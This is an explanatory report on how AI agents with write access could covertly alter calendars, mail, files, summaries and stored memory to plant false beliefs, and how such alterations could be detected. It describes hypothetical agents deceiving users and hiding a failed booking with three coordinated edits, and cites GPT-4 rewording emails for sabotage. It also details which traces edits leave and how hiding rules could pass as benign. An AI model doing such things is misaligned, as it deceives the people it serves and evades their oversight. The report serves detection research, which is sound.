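# Detecting AI agents that alter a user's files, calendar or inbox to change what the user believes

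## What it means to manipulate someone through their records

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, such as editing files or sending mail. A chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent can buy the tickets and book the hotel, to use an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Such work requires write access, which is permission to create, change, move or delete data rather than only read it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists only products with write access to a computer. It includes 30 widely used products, 24 of which were released or had their last major agent update in 2024 or 2025.

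People increasingly let AI agents edit their files, notes, calendar, mail, settings and the pages on their screens. Together these make up the user's environment, which the user relies on for information. An agent that can edit this environment can change what the user believes without telling them anything. Environment-level manipulation means changing a user's environment without their knowledge in order to change what they believe.

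No one has publicly confirmed a case of a deployed agent running a sustained campaign of this kind, but the permissions it would require are already in everyday use.

### What agents can change, and for how long

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each offer an assistant that connects to a person's Google account. The table's sources are Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* and several OpenAI help pages, mainly *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

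| | Mail | Calendar | Files | Acting without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Sends, replies, forwards; manages labels | Creates, updates and deletes events | Shares, moves and trashes files; edits documents live | In Auto mode, unless an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval |
| Google's Gemini Spark | Drafts, replies, forwards; applies labels | Changes times and places; cancels events | Renames, deletes and edits files | Possible for some actions, but not for edits to shared documents |
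| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Requests a permission that covers drafts, trash and labels | Requests a permission for calendar events | Creates, updates, moves, copies and deletes files | Under "Allow all actions", for eligible apps |

The mail permission in the last row is called gmail.modify, and OpenAI lists it among the permissions ChatGPT requests. xAI also requests it for its assistant Grok, but only after an organisation's administrators turn on the write tools. Until then, Grok can only search and read mail.

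By default, Claude asks the user before each action. In Auto mode it usually does not, and an automated check takes the user's place. Anthropic warns that this check "can miss risky actions". Google designed Spark to ask before it sends messages, makes purchases or modifies data, but warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents from two companies and found that they rarely emphasise deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code checks each action against a rule and gives the same result for the same action every time.

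The permission also lasts. Google and many other services use a standard called OAuth, which lets an app act on someone's account without learning the password. The app receives a temporary credential called an access token. When it expires, as Google explains to developers, the app can use a second credential, a refresh token, to get a new one without asking the user again. OAuth has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire, according to *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a working draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards. The forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period* quotes a list of Google's reasons for ending access: the user revokes it, nobody uses the token for six months, the user changes a password and the token covers Gmail, or the account has too many tokens. An agent that checks the inbox every morning will never reach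 the six-month limit. Google sometimes offers users a time limit when they grant access, and they can withdraw it at any time.

*The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Google's Spark as an agent that keeps working after the user closes the laptop. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, a user can keep up to 50 schedules active, which can run anywhere from hourly to yearly or whenever a certain kind of email arrives. ChatGPT can also start a task when new mail arrives, and OpenAI tells users to pause or delete the task, or disconnect Gmail, to stop it. Choosing a stricter approval setting changes when ChatGPT asks for approval but does not remove its access. Turning Spark off does not undo the changes it has already made to files.

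Much of this access is wider than the job requires, a problem that predates AI agents. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 apps that connect to Google accounts. The reference manager Zotero edits citations in one document but asks for permission to see, edit, create and delete every file in the user's Drive. The scheduling service Doodle needs only to see free time and add events but asks for permission to edit events on all calendars. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes the excess to the design of the OAuth standard, in which a permission covers a type of action, such as editing events, and cannot be limited to the particular event or change the user had in mind. An agent with permission to move a dentist's appointment therefore has permission to move everything else in the calendar.

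### Four cases with one tenant

Suppose a tenant must tell the landlord by 30 June whether to end the lease, and has saved that deadline in a calendar that an agent can edit.

A tenant asks an AI agent whether to move out, and the agent replies that rents nearby have gone up and that staying would be wiser. This is persuasion in conversation. Whether the advice is sound or slanted, the tenant can see that the agent is giving it, and can argue back or ask someone else.

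In another version, the landlord extends the deadline and the tenant tells the agent to change the entry to 31 July. This is ordinary editing, and it makes the calendar correct.

The agent might instead take a letter about the tenant's parking space for one about the flat, and change the entry to 31 July. This is an honest mistake, but it is also a misleading alteration, which is a change that leaves the user with a false belief, intentionally or not.

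In the last version, the agent changes the entry to 31 July so that the tenant will miss the deadline and stay. Only this version is environment-level manipulation. But the calendar looks the same afterwards in all three versions with an edit, and a bare record of the edit would also be the same, showing only that the agent changed the date of one event.

"So that" implies a purpose, even when the subject is software. Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without crediting the systems with human-like intentions. "So that" can be read the same way here, to mean that the change happened because of its expected effect on what the user believes. The purpose may also be someone else's. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if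 they came from its user. Google's examples in its warning about Spark are stolen data, mail sent without the user's knowledge and malicious code. None involves changing the user's own records to plant a false belief, although prompt injection would work for that too.

This definition fits within broader ones. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. The paper studies conversations, but its definition doesn't require one. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes a closer parallel in smart glasses, where a system could adjust what a shopper sees in a store or add "virtual blinders" so that the wearer never notices certain things. This is a forecast that isn't based on an observed case. Hiding things in this way is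 a form of observation interference, which is any action by an assistant that reduces or distorts what a person can observe. Such interference can be harmless, as when an agent mutes a noisy alert.

### Influence without a speaker

Most of the evidence on AI influence concerns what systems say to people. The broadest review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), draws on more than 100 experts. It describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrasts this with rational persuasion by honest argument. It also notes that researchers disagree about how to separate the two.

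A table of representative experiments lists seven, with between 108 and 76,977 participants. In all seven, the influence came through text, either written in advance or produced in conversation with the participant. After talking with an AI system, people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points after talking with another person. Three rounds of conversation lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. In the experiment that is perhaps closest to influence through records, 1,506 people wrote about social media while an AI system suggested text. Their beliefs moved 13 points toward the slant of the suggestions, and fewer than 30% noticed any slant. They did know, however, that an assistant was making suggestions.

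Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better there than human-written content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. They suggest manipulation may be harder in real life because distributing content costs more than producing it, people have more to lose by wrongly changing their minds, and competing viewpoints weaken the influence of any single source.

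These reasons apply poorly to records. An agent that edits a calendar easily reaches the tenant, who opens it every day. The tenant seldom has another calendar to compare it with. The agent also doesn't need to talk the tenant out of anything, since most people put a date in a calendar so that they can stop remembering it. This is inference, and no experiment in the table tests it. The percentages above don't apply here either, because they mostly measure how much people's stated opinions changed, and a deadline is a matter of fact.

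Altering a record hides who is making the claim. A person who hears advice can ask who is giving it and what they stand to gain, but the tenant who reads "31 July" sees what looks like their own entry and has no one to distrust. A common safeguard against false answers also fails here. Claude's replies link to the emails, events or documents it used so that the user can check them. If the agent has changed the event, it can accurately report what the calendar now says, and the link will lead to the altered entry and appear to confirm the answer.

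Bengio and colleagues expect agents to add to the risk of manipulation because they can do research, buy things and deal with third parties. They give the example of an agent that orders presents for its target. They add that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail, and that manipulation of any kind "can be difficult to detect in practice". They do not include changes to the user's own records among their examples.

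### Three questions for detection

The question "Did the agent manipulate the tenant?" is too large to investigate at once. It consists of three smaller questions, and each needs its own evidence.

An investigator can find out whether anything changed by comparing the calendar with an older copy or by reading a reliable list of edits, without knowing what the entry means or whether it is true.

*Did the change mislead?* The investigator needs the landlord's letter to learn the real deadline, and evidence of what the tenant came to believe. Some changes make a record more accurate. A false entry can do no harm if the tenant remembers the date, but it may instead make the tenant doubt a correct memory, which is the effect people seek when they gaslight a partner. An agent can also mislead the tenant while leaving every remaining record true, by deleting the landlord's email or moving it to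 a folder where the tenant won't see it.

A single edit is rarely enough to establish whether someone or something made it to mislead. The evidence has to come from the instructions the agent received, any reasoning it wrote down, hidden text in the material it read, or a series of "mistakes" that all favor the same outcome. The base rate of manipulation also matters. If nearly all of an agent's edits are ordinary, most of the alarms raised by even a careful test will be false.

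How far an investigation must go depends on who needs the findings. To get the right date before 30 June, the tenant only needs to know that the entry is wrong. Anyone deciding whether the agent can keep its access, or whether its developer has a serious problem, also needs to know why it is wrong.

### Logs, fingerprints and seals

An audit log records who or what did which action to which data, and when. A useful entry for the tenant would show that the agent changed the lease deadline from 30 June to 31 July, with the date and time of the change. Users usually see less detail than this. Spark has a panel listing the files it read or updated during a task, and many online services show an account-activity log, which is a list or notice of logins, devices and changes.

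A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If a single character in the landlord's letter changes, the fingerprint changes too, so a person who kept only the old fingerprint can tell that the letter was altered. The fingerprint does not show what changed or who changed it. It also does not help if it is stored with the letter in a folder the agent can edit, because the agent could replace both.

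A digital signature partly closes that gap. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check against the signed data. If the landlord signs the letter this way, the agent cannot change the date without invalidating the signature. But a valid signature shows only that the letter was signed with that key and has not changed since. The landlord can still sign a letter with the wrong date in it, and an agent that can use the tenant's key could put a valid signature on a false note.

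It is safer to call such systems tamper-evident, meaning that the data may still be open to change but anyone who checks can detect the change. People often call them tamper-proof, which would mean that nobody can alter the data at all. That is very hard to promise, because someone usually has enough control over the machine to change what is stored on it. The foil seal on a medicine bottle is also tamper-evident. It does not stop anyone from opening the bottle, it helps only a buyer who looks at it, and it cannot restore the original contents once broken. To recover the real deadline, the tenant needs an independent copy that the agent cannot change, such as the landlord's letter on paper.

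## Ways of altering files, calendars, inboxes and screens

Almost anything an agent with write access does to a record is one of eight operations: inserting, deleting, rewording, moving, hiding, delaying or reordering something, or changing its date or author. People use assistants to do these things, so none of the eight is suspicious by itself.

The table shows how each operation looks to the user and what trace it usually leaves. The log entries in the last column come from Google's *Calendar log events*, *Gmail log events* and *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery*. For the mail system Exchange, they come from Microsoft's guide to its audit records and *Use audit log searching to investigate common support issues*. The rest of the table is inference from how such software normally works.

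| Operation | What the user sees | False belief that can follow | Usual trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | A new entry or message among the old ones | Someone agreed to this | The time of creation, and the account or app that created it |
| Delete | Nothing | The message never came | A log entry and, for a while, a recoverable copy |
| Reword | A familiar document under its old title | The terms were always like this | A new modification time, and an older version if the service keeps one |
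| Move | An item missing from its usual place | Nobody sent it, or someone has dealt with it | A log entry for the move or the archiving; a search still finds the item |
| Hide | A quieter inbox or a shorter list | Nothing needs attention | A new filing rule or a changed setting |
| Delay | A message or reminder that turns up late | There was no hurry, or the sender was slow | A gap between two recorded times |
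| Reorder | The same items in another order | The top item is the newest, cheapest or most urgent | Perhaps a changed sort setting, often nothing |
| Change a date or author | An ordinary entry | The event is later, or a colleague wrote this | The new value, though not always the old one |

"Moving" a calendar entry to another day is a change of date in the table's terms, because the entry stays where it was and its content changes.

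Most of these traces are in places the user never looks. Google and Microsoft wrote their log pages for the administrators of organisations, who can search everyone's records. An administrator can pick out actions that an AI agent performed in Google's calendar log, and a separate field shows whether the user approved them. The log has a field for an event's old title but lists none for its old start time. An administrator who looked up the tenant's entry might therefore find the new date and the time of the edit, but not learn that the entry used to be on 30 June.

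### Files and notes

Security teams already know these acts from human intruders. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that intruders use. Its entry *Data Manipulation* (2020) covers inserting, deleting and altering stored data, including Office files, databases and saved emails. The entry lists effects on "organizational understanding, and decision making" among the possible aims. This is close to environment-level manipulation, with an intruder in the agent's place. One example is APT38, a North Korean hacking group that created, deleted and altered records in databases for payments over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

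MITRE adds that intruders probably need special expertise and a long time to gather information to get the effect they want in a complex system. A personal agent can skip most of that work. It has access from the first day, and it can use the user's mail to work out which date matters and which message would contradict a false date.

Intruders also change the dates on files, which is called timestomping. MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2020) lists almost 60 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that do it or can do it. Windows keeps two sets of times for each file. Ordinary programs can alter the set that the user sees, but altering the other usually requires deeper access to the system, so a mismatch between the two can reveal the change. Some intruders alter both. In one of the listed cases, an intruder who breached Mexican government systems had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent,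 keep the original times on files to avoid detection. The agent was following its user's orders to hide the activity from investigators, not misleading its user.

Rewording an email takes more skill than changing a date. In *Killer Apps*, Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024) asked whether a language model could alter business emails subtly enough to confuse readers. They started with the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*, which the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, wrote in 1944 for civilians in enemy territory. Its advice includes misfiling essential documents and confusing similar names. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 material from the manual and asked how an AI program could disrupt an organisation without anyone noticing. It suggested, among other things, altering the wording of emails, sending documents to the wrong people and manipulating meeting schedules.

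They then tried the rewording on messages from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In their printed example, someone at Duke Energy asks Enron for documents about a power plant called Lincoln. GPT-4 changed Lincoln to Washington, May 2000 to June 2000, the name Mostardi & Platt to Mostardi & Rossi, and the date of a breakdown from 5 July to 6 August. It also added two requests, one of them for five years of safety reports and incident records, which would have taken someone at Enron a lot of work.

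Feldman and colleagues argued that a recipient would mistake these changes for ordinary bureaucracy, but they did not test their examples on readers to see whether anyone was confused. Their own example gives some reason for doubt. They had told the model not to change the subject line, so the altered email asks about Washington under a subject line that names Lincoln. They were also trying to cause general confusion, which doesn't require the records to agree with each other, whereas planting a particular false belief does.

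In one hypothetical method, a system connected to the mail could store two versions of each message, showing the original to its sender and the altered one to everybody else. The sender wouldn't notice the change, because each person's own copy would look right to them.

GPT-4 is long out of date and current models write much better, so the open question now is whether readers notice changed records. Researchers have tested this in other settings.

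### Calendars

A calendar entry is short, and people act on every part of it. If an agent changes the location or video link, the user goes to the wrong place. If it removes a guest from a meeting, the others may conclude that the guest lost interest, and if it declines an invitation on the user's behalf, the organiser wrongly believes that the user declined. Deleting a reminder can make a busy person miss an appointment that is still in the calendar on the correct day.

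An agent is more likely to be caught altering a shared event than a private one. A change to a meeting usually appears in the other guests' calendars too, and the service may email them about it, so several people have a chance to object. Google's log lets administrators track those notifications. Private entries, such as a lease deadline or a reminder to phone the dentist, have no other guests, so nobody else will see them change.

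### Mail

An agent can keep a message from the user without changing its text, by archiving it, deleting it or marking it as read. Google's log uses separate codes for archiving and permanent deletion. Microsoft explains that Exchange users can recover a message deleted from the Deleted Items folder until a retention period ends, but a user who doesn't know a message is missing has no reason to look for it.

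An agent can also create an inbox rule, which the mail service applies to every new message that meets its conditions. One rule can hide a sender's messages for months without the agent doing anything further.

Intruders who break into a mailbox set up rules to hide messages so often that ATT&CK has an entry for it, "Email Hiding Rules". According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which matches ATT&CK's techniques to defences, the rules delete messages or move them to less noticeable folders, and intruders use them to hide security alerts or replies to fraudulent mail they have sent from the account. Some organisations have rules that apply to everyone's mail, and an intruder who controls those may be able to delete or modify all messages on a given topic.

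*Email Hiding Rules*, from the security company Red Canary, counts 428 threats of this kind, affecting 8.3% of the company's customers. Intruders often hide messages in RSS Feeds and Conversation History, two built-in folders that people rarely open, and they also use Archive. Marking a message as read keeps the unread count from going up. Many of the rules have names like "aaa" or a row of punctuation marks. Some filter for words such as "hacked", "phishing" and "is this legit", the last presumably to catch worried replies, and others filter for "payroll", "bank" or "vendor".

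These are the habits of outsiders who have broken in, and an agent would not need them. If it named a rule "Suppliers", filtered for one supplier's address and moved the mail to Archive, the rule would look like one a tidy person might well have made. A sample record in Microsoft's guide is similarly ambiguous. It shows a new rule that moves all mail from Microsoft's security address into a folder called Security. The record would look the same whether an administrator created the rule to keep mail organized or an intruder created it to hide alerts.

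MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Email Hiding Rules* (2025) mostly suggests watching for suspicious keywords and unusual rule changes. It also suggests looking for incoming messages that are missing from the inbox shortly after someone added a rule, which would work even against a rule with a harmless-sounding name.

### Displayed pages, summaries and the agent's memory

A stored record can stay correct while the screen shows something else. ATT&CK lists this as a separate technique, runtime data manipulation, in another entry of MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020). APT38 also used this technique, with software that altered PDF data as the file was opened to hide the fraudulent transfers from the reader. Anyone who checks only the stored data will miss this kind of change.

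MITRE describes intruders who replace or modify the program that displays the data. An AI agent can achieve the same effect with less effort when the user reads its summary instead of the data itself. If the tenant asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent can leave out the landlord's letter, put it last, or describe a deadline as a suggestion. A log of edits won't reveal this, because the agent hasn't edited any records. The tenant can discover it only by opening the inbox, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. An agent that operates a web browser could in principle also change the page the user sees, for example by removing the cheapest offer from a list.

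Many assistants also keep notes about the user from one conversation to the next. If an agent stores the false note "lease deadline is 31 July", its later answers, drafts and summaries may all repeat that date, even after the tenant has corrected the calendar. Deleting a note can also do harm. Without the instruction "warn me a week before any deadline", the agent will give no warning, and the tenant may assume that no deadline is near. Users seldom read these notes, and some products do not show them in full. Others may show only the current notes, with no record of earlier versions.

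No observed case stands behind these possibilities for summaries and memory. They follow from what the tools can do.

### The supplier's delivery date

The examples so far each involve one change, but a false belief is more likely to last if several records support it. In the following invented case, three small edits support the same false belief.

A supplier offers to deliver an order on 3 March. The user writes the date in a note and in the calendar, then asks an AI assistant to book the delivery. The assistant fails to make the booking. It then changes the date in the note to 13 March, moves the calendar entry to the same day, and archives a reminder from the supplier asking for confirmation of 3 March. On the 3rd, a colleague who knew about the offer asks why nothing has arrived. The user finds 13 March in both the note and the calendar and concludes that the colleague misremembered.

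Each edit would look like routine tidying. Suppliers often postpone deliveries, and if this one had, changing the note would have been right. Once the date in the note is the 13th, moving the calendar entry seems only to make the two records match. Archiving reminders is a large part of what people want from an assistant that handles their mail, and this reminder is unaltered and can still be found by searching.

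The edits depend on each other, though. If the assistant had changed only the note, the calendar would still have shown the 3rd, and the mismatch would have given the user a reason to check. With both changed, the user sees two records that agree and seem independent, although the assistant edited both. The reminder, which came from someone outside, was the only message in the inbox that would have contradicted them. The colleague's memory is then the only evidence against two written records, and the user believes the records.

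The user now falsely believes that delivery is due on the 13th and that the colleague has a poor memory. The first belief hides the failed booking for another ten days. The second may last longer, because the user will be slower to listen the next time the colleague disputes something in the records.

Still, three matching edits do not prove that the assistant meant to mislead. It might have misread the supplier's date as 13 March, changed the note and calendar to match, and archived the reminder as already dealt with. That one honest mistake would explain all three edits and a late booking. The order of events could help distinguish the two explanations. A misreading is harder to argue if the assistant recorded the booking as failed, opened a reminder containing the date 3 March, and only then wrote 13 March in the note. But the evidence is scattered, with the calendar edit in one log, the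 archiving in another, and the note's old text available only if the notes app keeps earlier versions.

### Leaving things out

The assistant misled the user about the delivery in two ways. Changing the note and the calendar was falsification, because both records now contain something untrue. Archiving the reminder was omission, because it only hid a true statement.

An agent can mislead a user just by hiding or deleting information. Suppose the supplier had first written that delivery would be "around the middle of March" and then, a week later, offered 3 March. The assistant archives the second email and deletes the note and the calendar entry. When the user looks for the date, they find the first email and believe that the order will arrive in the middle of the month. The supplier did write that email, so a check for tampering would find nothing, whether or not the email was digitally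 signed. An agent can mislead in the same way when it prepares a summary, for example by quoting three genuine reviews of a hotel and leaving out the fourth.

Of the eight operations, the three usually used to falsify information are rewording, changing a date or author, and inserting something untrue. Deleting, moving, hiding, delaying and reordering leave the remaining text unchanged. An agent can also add so many accurate entries that an important true one drops off the screen.

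Intruders may remove only the items likely to draw attention and keep enough of the rest for the system to look normal, according to MITRE's *Indicator Removal*. A user would notice an empty inbox but could easily miss a single deleted message.

The two kinds of change need different evidence. An investigator can expose the false date in the note with one trustworthy copy of it. Exposing an omission requires a complete list from another source, such as the supplier's own record of sent mail, to show what is missing. The investigator must then judge whether the omission is misleading, because every summary leaves things out and tidying an inbox means archiving messages. An omission is a misleading alteration only if the missing item would have changed what the user came to believe. The supplier's reminder would have done so because it had the right date in it, but most of the messages that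 an assistant archives in a day would not.

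## Why people accept altered records as true

In the invented supplier case, the user believes two altered records and doubts a colleague who remembers the right date. To test whether real people behave this way, psychologists have secretly changed participants' notes, choices and statements. In the experiments below, researchers made each change by hand or with a purpose-built program, not with an AI agent, so the results show how people respond to an altered record, whoever altered it.

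### A word added to the list

The experiments closest to an agent editing someone's notes come from the University of Waterloo. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) had students listen to a list of about twenty unrelated words and type each one into a text file. The screen then went dark while the students counted backwards aloud by sevens for 30 seconds. When it came back on, they wrote down the words they had heard, with the file open, and rated from 0 to 100% how sure they were that each word had been on the list.

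The students did this four times. Nobody tampered with the file in the first three rounds, which gave the students reason to trust it. In the fourth, while they were counting, a researcher added one word to the file from another computer. The words on the list were all unrelated, so the added one did not look out of place.

All 72 students in the first experiment wrote down the added word. This is weak evidence that they believed it was genuine, because there was no penalty for writing a word down, and 19 of the students gave it a confidence of 0%. They may have thought the task was to copy out the file. The confidence ratings are more informative. When the added word was in the middle of the list, mean confidence that it was genuine was 79%, compared with 89% for the words the students had really heard. When it came first, the mean was only 46%, and roughly as many students were nearly sure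 it was false as were nearly sure it was genuine. The students were also less sure of genuine words in first place, which explains part of the difference between the two positions.

In the second experiment, Risko and colleagues tested whether the students would themselves remember the added word as part of the list. After the last list, they took the file away, had the students count backwards again, and then showed them words one at a time, asking whether each had been on that list. The third experiment repeated this test with more people. In the earlier step, when the file was still available, these students rated each word on a four-point scale instead of copying it out.

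| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 40 | 120 |
| Accepted the added word with the file open | All wrote it down | All wrote it down | 77% when it stood first, 78% mid-list |
| Picked it out when told that a word might have been added | 53% when it stood first, 28% mid-list | 28% (mid-list only) | 27% when it stood first, 18% mid-list |
| Accepted the added word later, without the file | Not tested | 60% | 50% when it stood first, 45% mid-list |
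| Accepted genuine words later, without the file | Not tested | 66% | 70% |

The third row matters most for detection because by then the researchers had told the students that a word might have been added to the last list and asked them to find it. The students did better than the roughly 5% expected from guessing, but when the added word was in the middle of the list, more than seven in ten still chose a word they had really heard.

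Some of the false memories may have been ordinary confusion about where a word came from. Without the file, students accepted the added word 45% to 60% of the time and almost never accepted words that were entirely new to them (2.5% in the second experiment and 4% in the third). However, they had read the added word in their own file a few minutes earlier, so they were right that they had come across it and wrong only about where. They also accepted 40% and 35% of the words they had heard in the previous list. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the rate for the added word no longer differed significantly from the rate for those words.

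That confusion could be enough to mislead the tenant with the lease. After reading "31 July" in the calendar several times, the tenant may start to remember 31 July as the correct date, and then can't use that memory to check the calendar.

The students were consistently less sure of the word added to the file than of genuine ones. In the third experiment, even those who accepted a word added mid-list took about 1.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 for a genuine word in the same position. The difference was only borderline in one version of the analysis, but it suggests that some people hesitated before accepting the word.

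### What a warning changes

*On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people do better once they know that someone can alter their file. In the first of its three experiments, 32 students went through four rounds like those above. A message then told them which word the researchers had typed into their file and asked whether they had noticed. Only 19% said yes. When the researchers added another word to a fifth list, acceptance of the added word fell from 94% to 72%.

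The second experiment took place online with 160 people, half of whom never saw the message. Participants typed only the words they believed they had been shown, so that accepting the added word took some effort. The share who typed the added word fell from 78% to 41% among those who saw the message, and from 65% to 58% among those who did not.

In the third experiment, the researchers told half of another 160 people that they would not have their file for the final test, then gave it to them anyway. In this group, 44% accepted the added word, compared with 66% of those who had expected to have the file. When asked to find the added word, 75% of this group chose correctly, compared with 54% of the others.

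These improvements could mean that people had become suspicious of everything in the file, or better at telling the false word from the genuine ones. Pereira and colleagues favour the second explanation because people kept accepting the genuine words. In the second experiment, acceptance of the genuine comparison word was 93% before the message and 90% after it. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, but a general loss of trust would have lowered them noticeably.

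The evidence for better discrimination is not conclusive. In the second experiment, people who caught the first added word had accepted 80% of the genuine words in the three earlier rounds, compared with 93% among everyone else. Some people seem to catch false entries because they are strict about every entry. Pereira and colleagues also acknowledge that a slightly stricter standard could produce the same results as better discrimination, because it would exclude an unfamiliar word but keep words that people remembered well.

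This matters because most real records are more than a minute old. When a user learns that an agent has altered a two-year-old calendar, many true entries will feel as unfamiliar as the false ones, so applying a stricter standard would make the user doubt both. Participants in these experiments did not face this problem.

The warning was also unusually good, because it named the file and the exact word and came just before the next alteration. Even so, about four in ten people in the second experiment accepted the next false word.

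### When the record is the person's own answer

People can fail to notice when one of their own choices has been switched. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

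Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% when later reports were included. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Many participants fluently explained their supposed choice, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness, the failure to notice that the result of a choice is not what one chose.

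Later experiments applied the same idea to written answers. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people at a Swedish university marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve political proposals, such as returning control of schools to the state. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these across the midpoint, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong. Half of them only read their answers aloud, and half also had to explain them.

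Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table shows how often these new ratings were on the opposite side from their original answers.

| | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers they had accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered answers they had corrected | 10% | 10% |
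| Answers nobody had altered | 11% | 12% |

Some of this difference may arise because people were less confident about the answers they let pass than about those they corrected. The program chose at random which answers to alter, so comparing all the altered answers, accepted or not, with the untouched ones gives a fairer estimate. Within minutes, people's opinions had moved about 13 points further toward the false position, on a 100-point scale, where their answers had been altered than where they had not. After a week, the gap was still about 5 points.

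People who had to explain an altered answer they had accepted moved almost 10 points further in the first follow-up than people who had only read it aloud. A second experiment with 232 people reproduced the main results. People who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not.

Explaining an altered record to someone else could make the user surer of it. For example, if a colleague asks why a delivery hasn't arrived on 3 March, the user might defend the false date by explaining that the supplier must have needed more time. Strandberg and colleagues studied this effect with political opinions, so it may not extend to dates.

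### Altered witness statements

Witness statements are more like a diary or a meeting note than opinions are, because what someone saw is a matter of fact, while an opinion can change without anyone being wrong.

Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and had them mark how much they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as whether the older man wore glasses. While each person was busy with something else, an experimenter used hidden stickers to alter three of their answers. A second experimenter discussed the answers with each participant. Participants then filled in a differently worded questionnaire about the film.

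Participants accepted 39% of the altered answers and corrected the rest, and 72% of participants accepted at least one. After accepting an alteration, they shifted their answer toward it in the final questionnaire 68% of the time. They changed their answers to only 19% of the unaltered statements. These figures exclude two ambiguous statements and eight people who suspected that someone had changed their answers. Stille and colleagues concede that, because the session ran without a break, some participants may just have been trying to stay consistent with what they had said minutes before.

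Only three of the 54 said during the discussion that the altered answers were not their own. The others who made corrections assumed that they had made a mistake, such as misreading a statement or putting the mark on the wrong side. One apologised for having been "sloppy". Of the corrected marks, 64% were to the altered side of the original mark, though usually not by much.

If users react in the same way, many will correct a false date that an agent has entered, blame themselves and never report it. They will then have no reason to check their other calendar entries.

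Kevin Cochran and colleagues ran two similar online experiments, published in 2016, and called the effect "memory blindness". The first had 186 participants, according to Scientific American's *Picture this*. They watched slides of a crime, reported what they remembered, and later saw their own reports with some details altered. When they described the crime again, their answers changed only for the altered details. Stille and colleagues point out that the method could not establish who had noticed the alterations. In the second experiment, people picked a suspect from a line-up and were later shown a different person as their choice. Of those who did not notice the swap, 54% changed their pick when asked again, and 57% of these changed it in line with the swap, which is just under a third of all who missed it.

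This research has drawn lawyers' attention because it could be used in court. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews work on eyewitness memory, suspect identification and false confessions.

### When people hold on to the original

Failing to notice a change does not always mean believing it. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then showed the ratings again, with three of them moved by three points, and asked people to justify them. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes, or about 41%, and missed the other 59%. (The paper's abstract reverses these, giving 41% as the share missed.)

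After participants completed some unrelated questionnaires, the researchers told them that some of their ratings had been altered, without saying which, and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the altered rating in only 2.7% of cases. They gave their exact original rating in about 46% and came within one point of it in about 85%. They remembered the unaltered ratings no better. People who had missed a change did not remember the original significantly worse than people who had noticed it.

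The alterations still had a small effect on what people remembered. On a ten-point scale, recalled ratings differed from the originals by an average of half a point when the researchers had altered the ratings and a quarter of a point when they had not. The extra error tended to go in the direction of the alteration. A small error would matter more in a date, because a nearly correct date isn't useful.

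The most likely reason the results differ from Strandberg's is that Sagana and colleagues told people about the alterations before testing them, while Strandberg and colleagues told them only after the last questionnaire. The questions also differed, since one group had to recall an earlier answer and the other had to say what they thought now. If the earlier disclosure is the reason, a user who learns about tampering soon enough may still be able to recall the truth, at least for things they once thought about.

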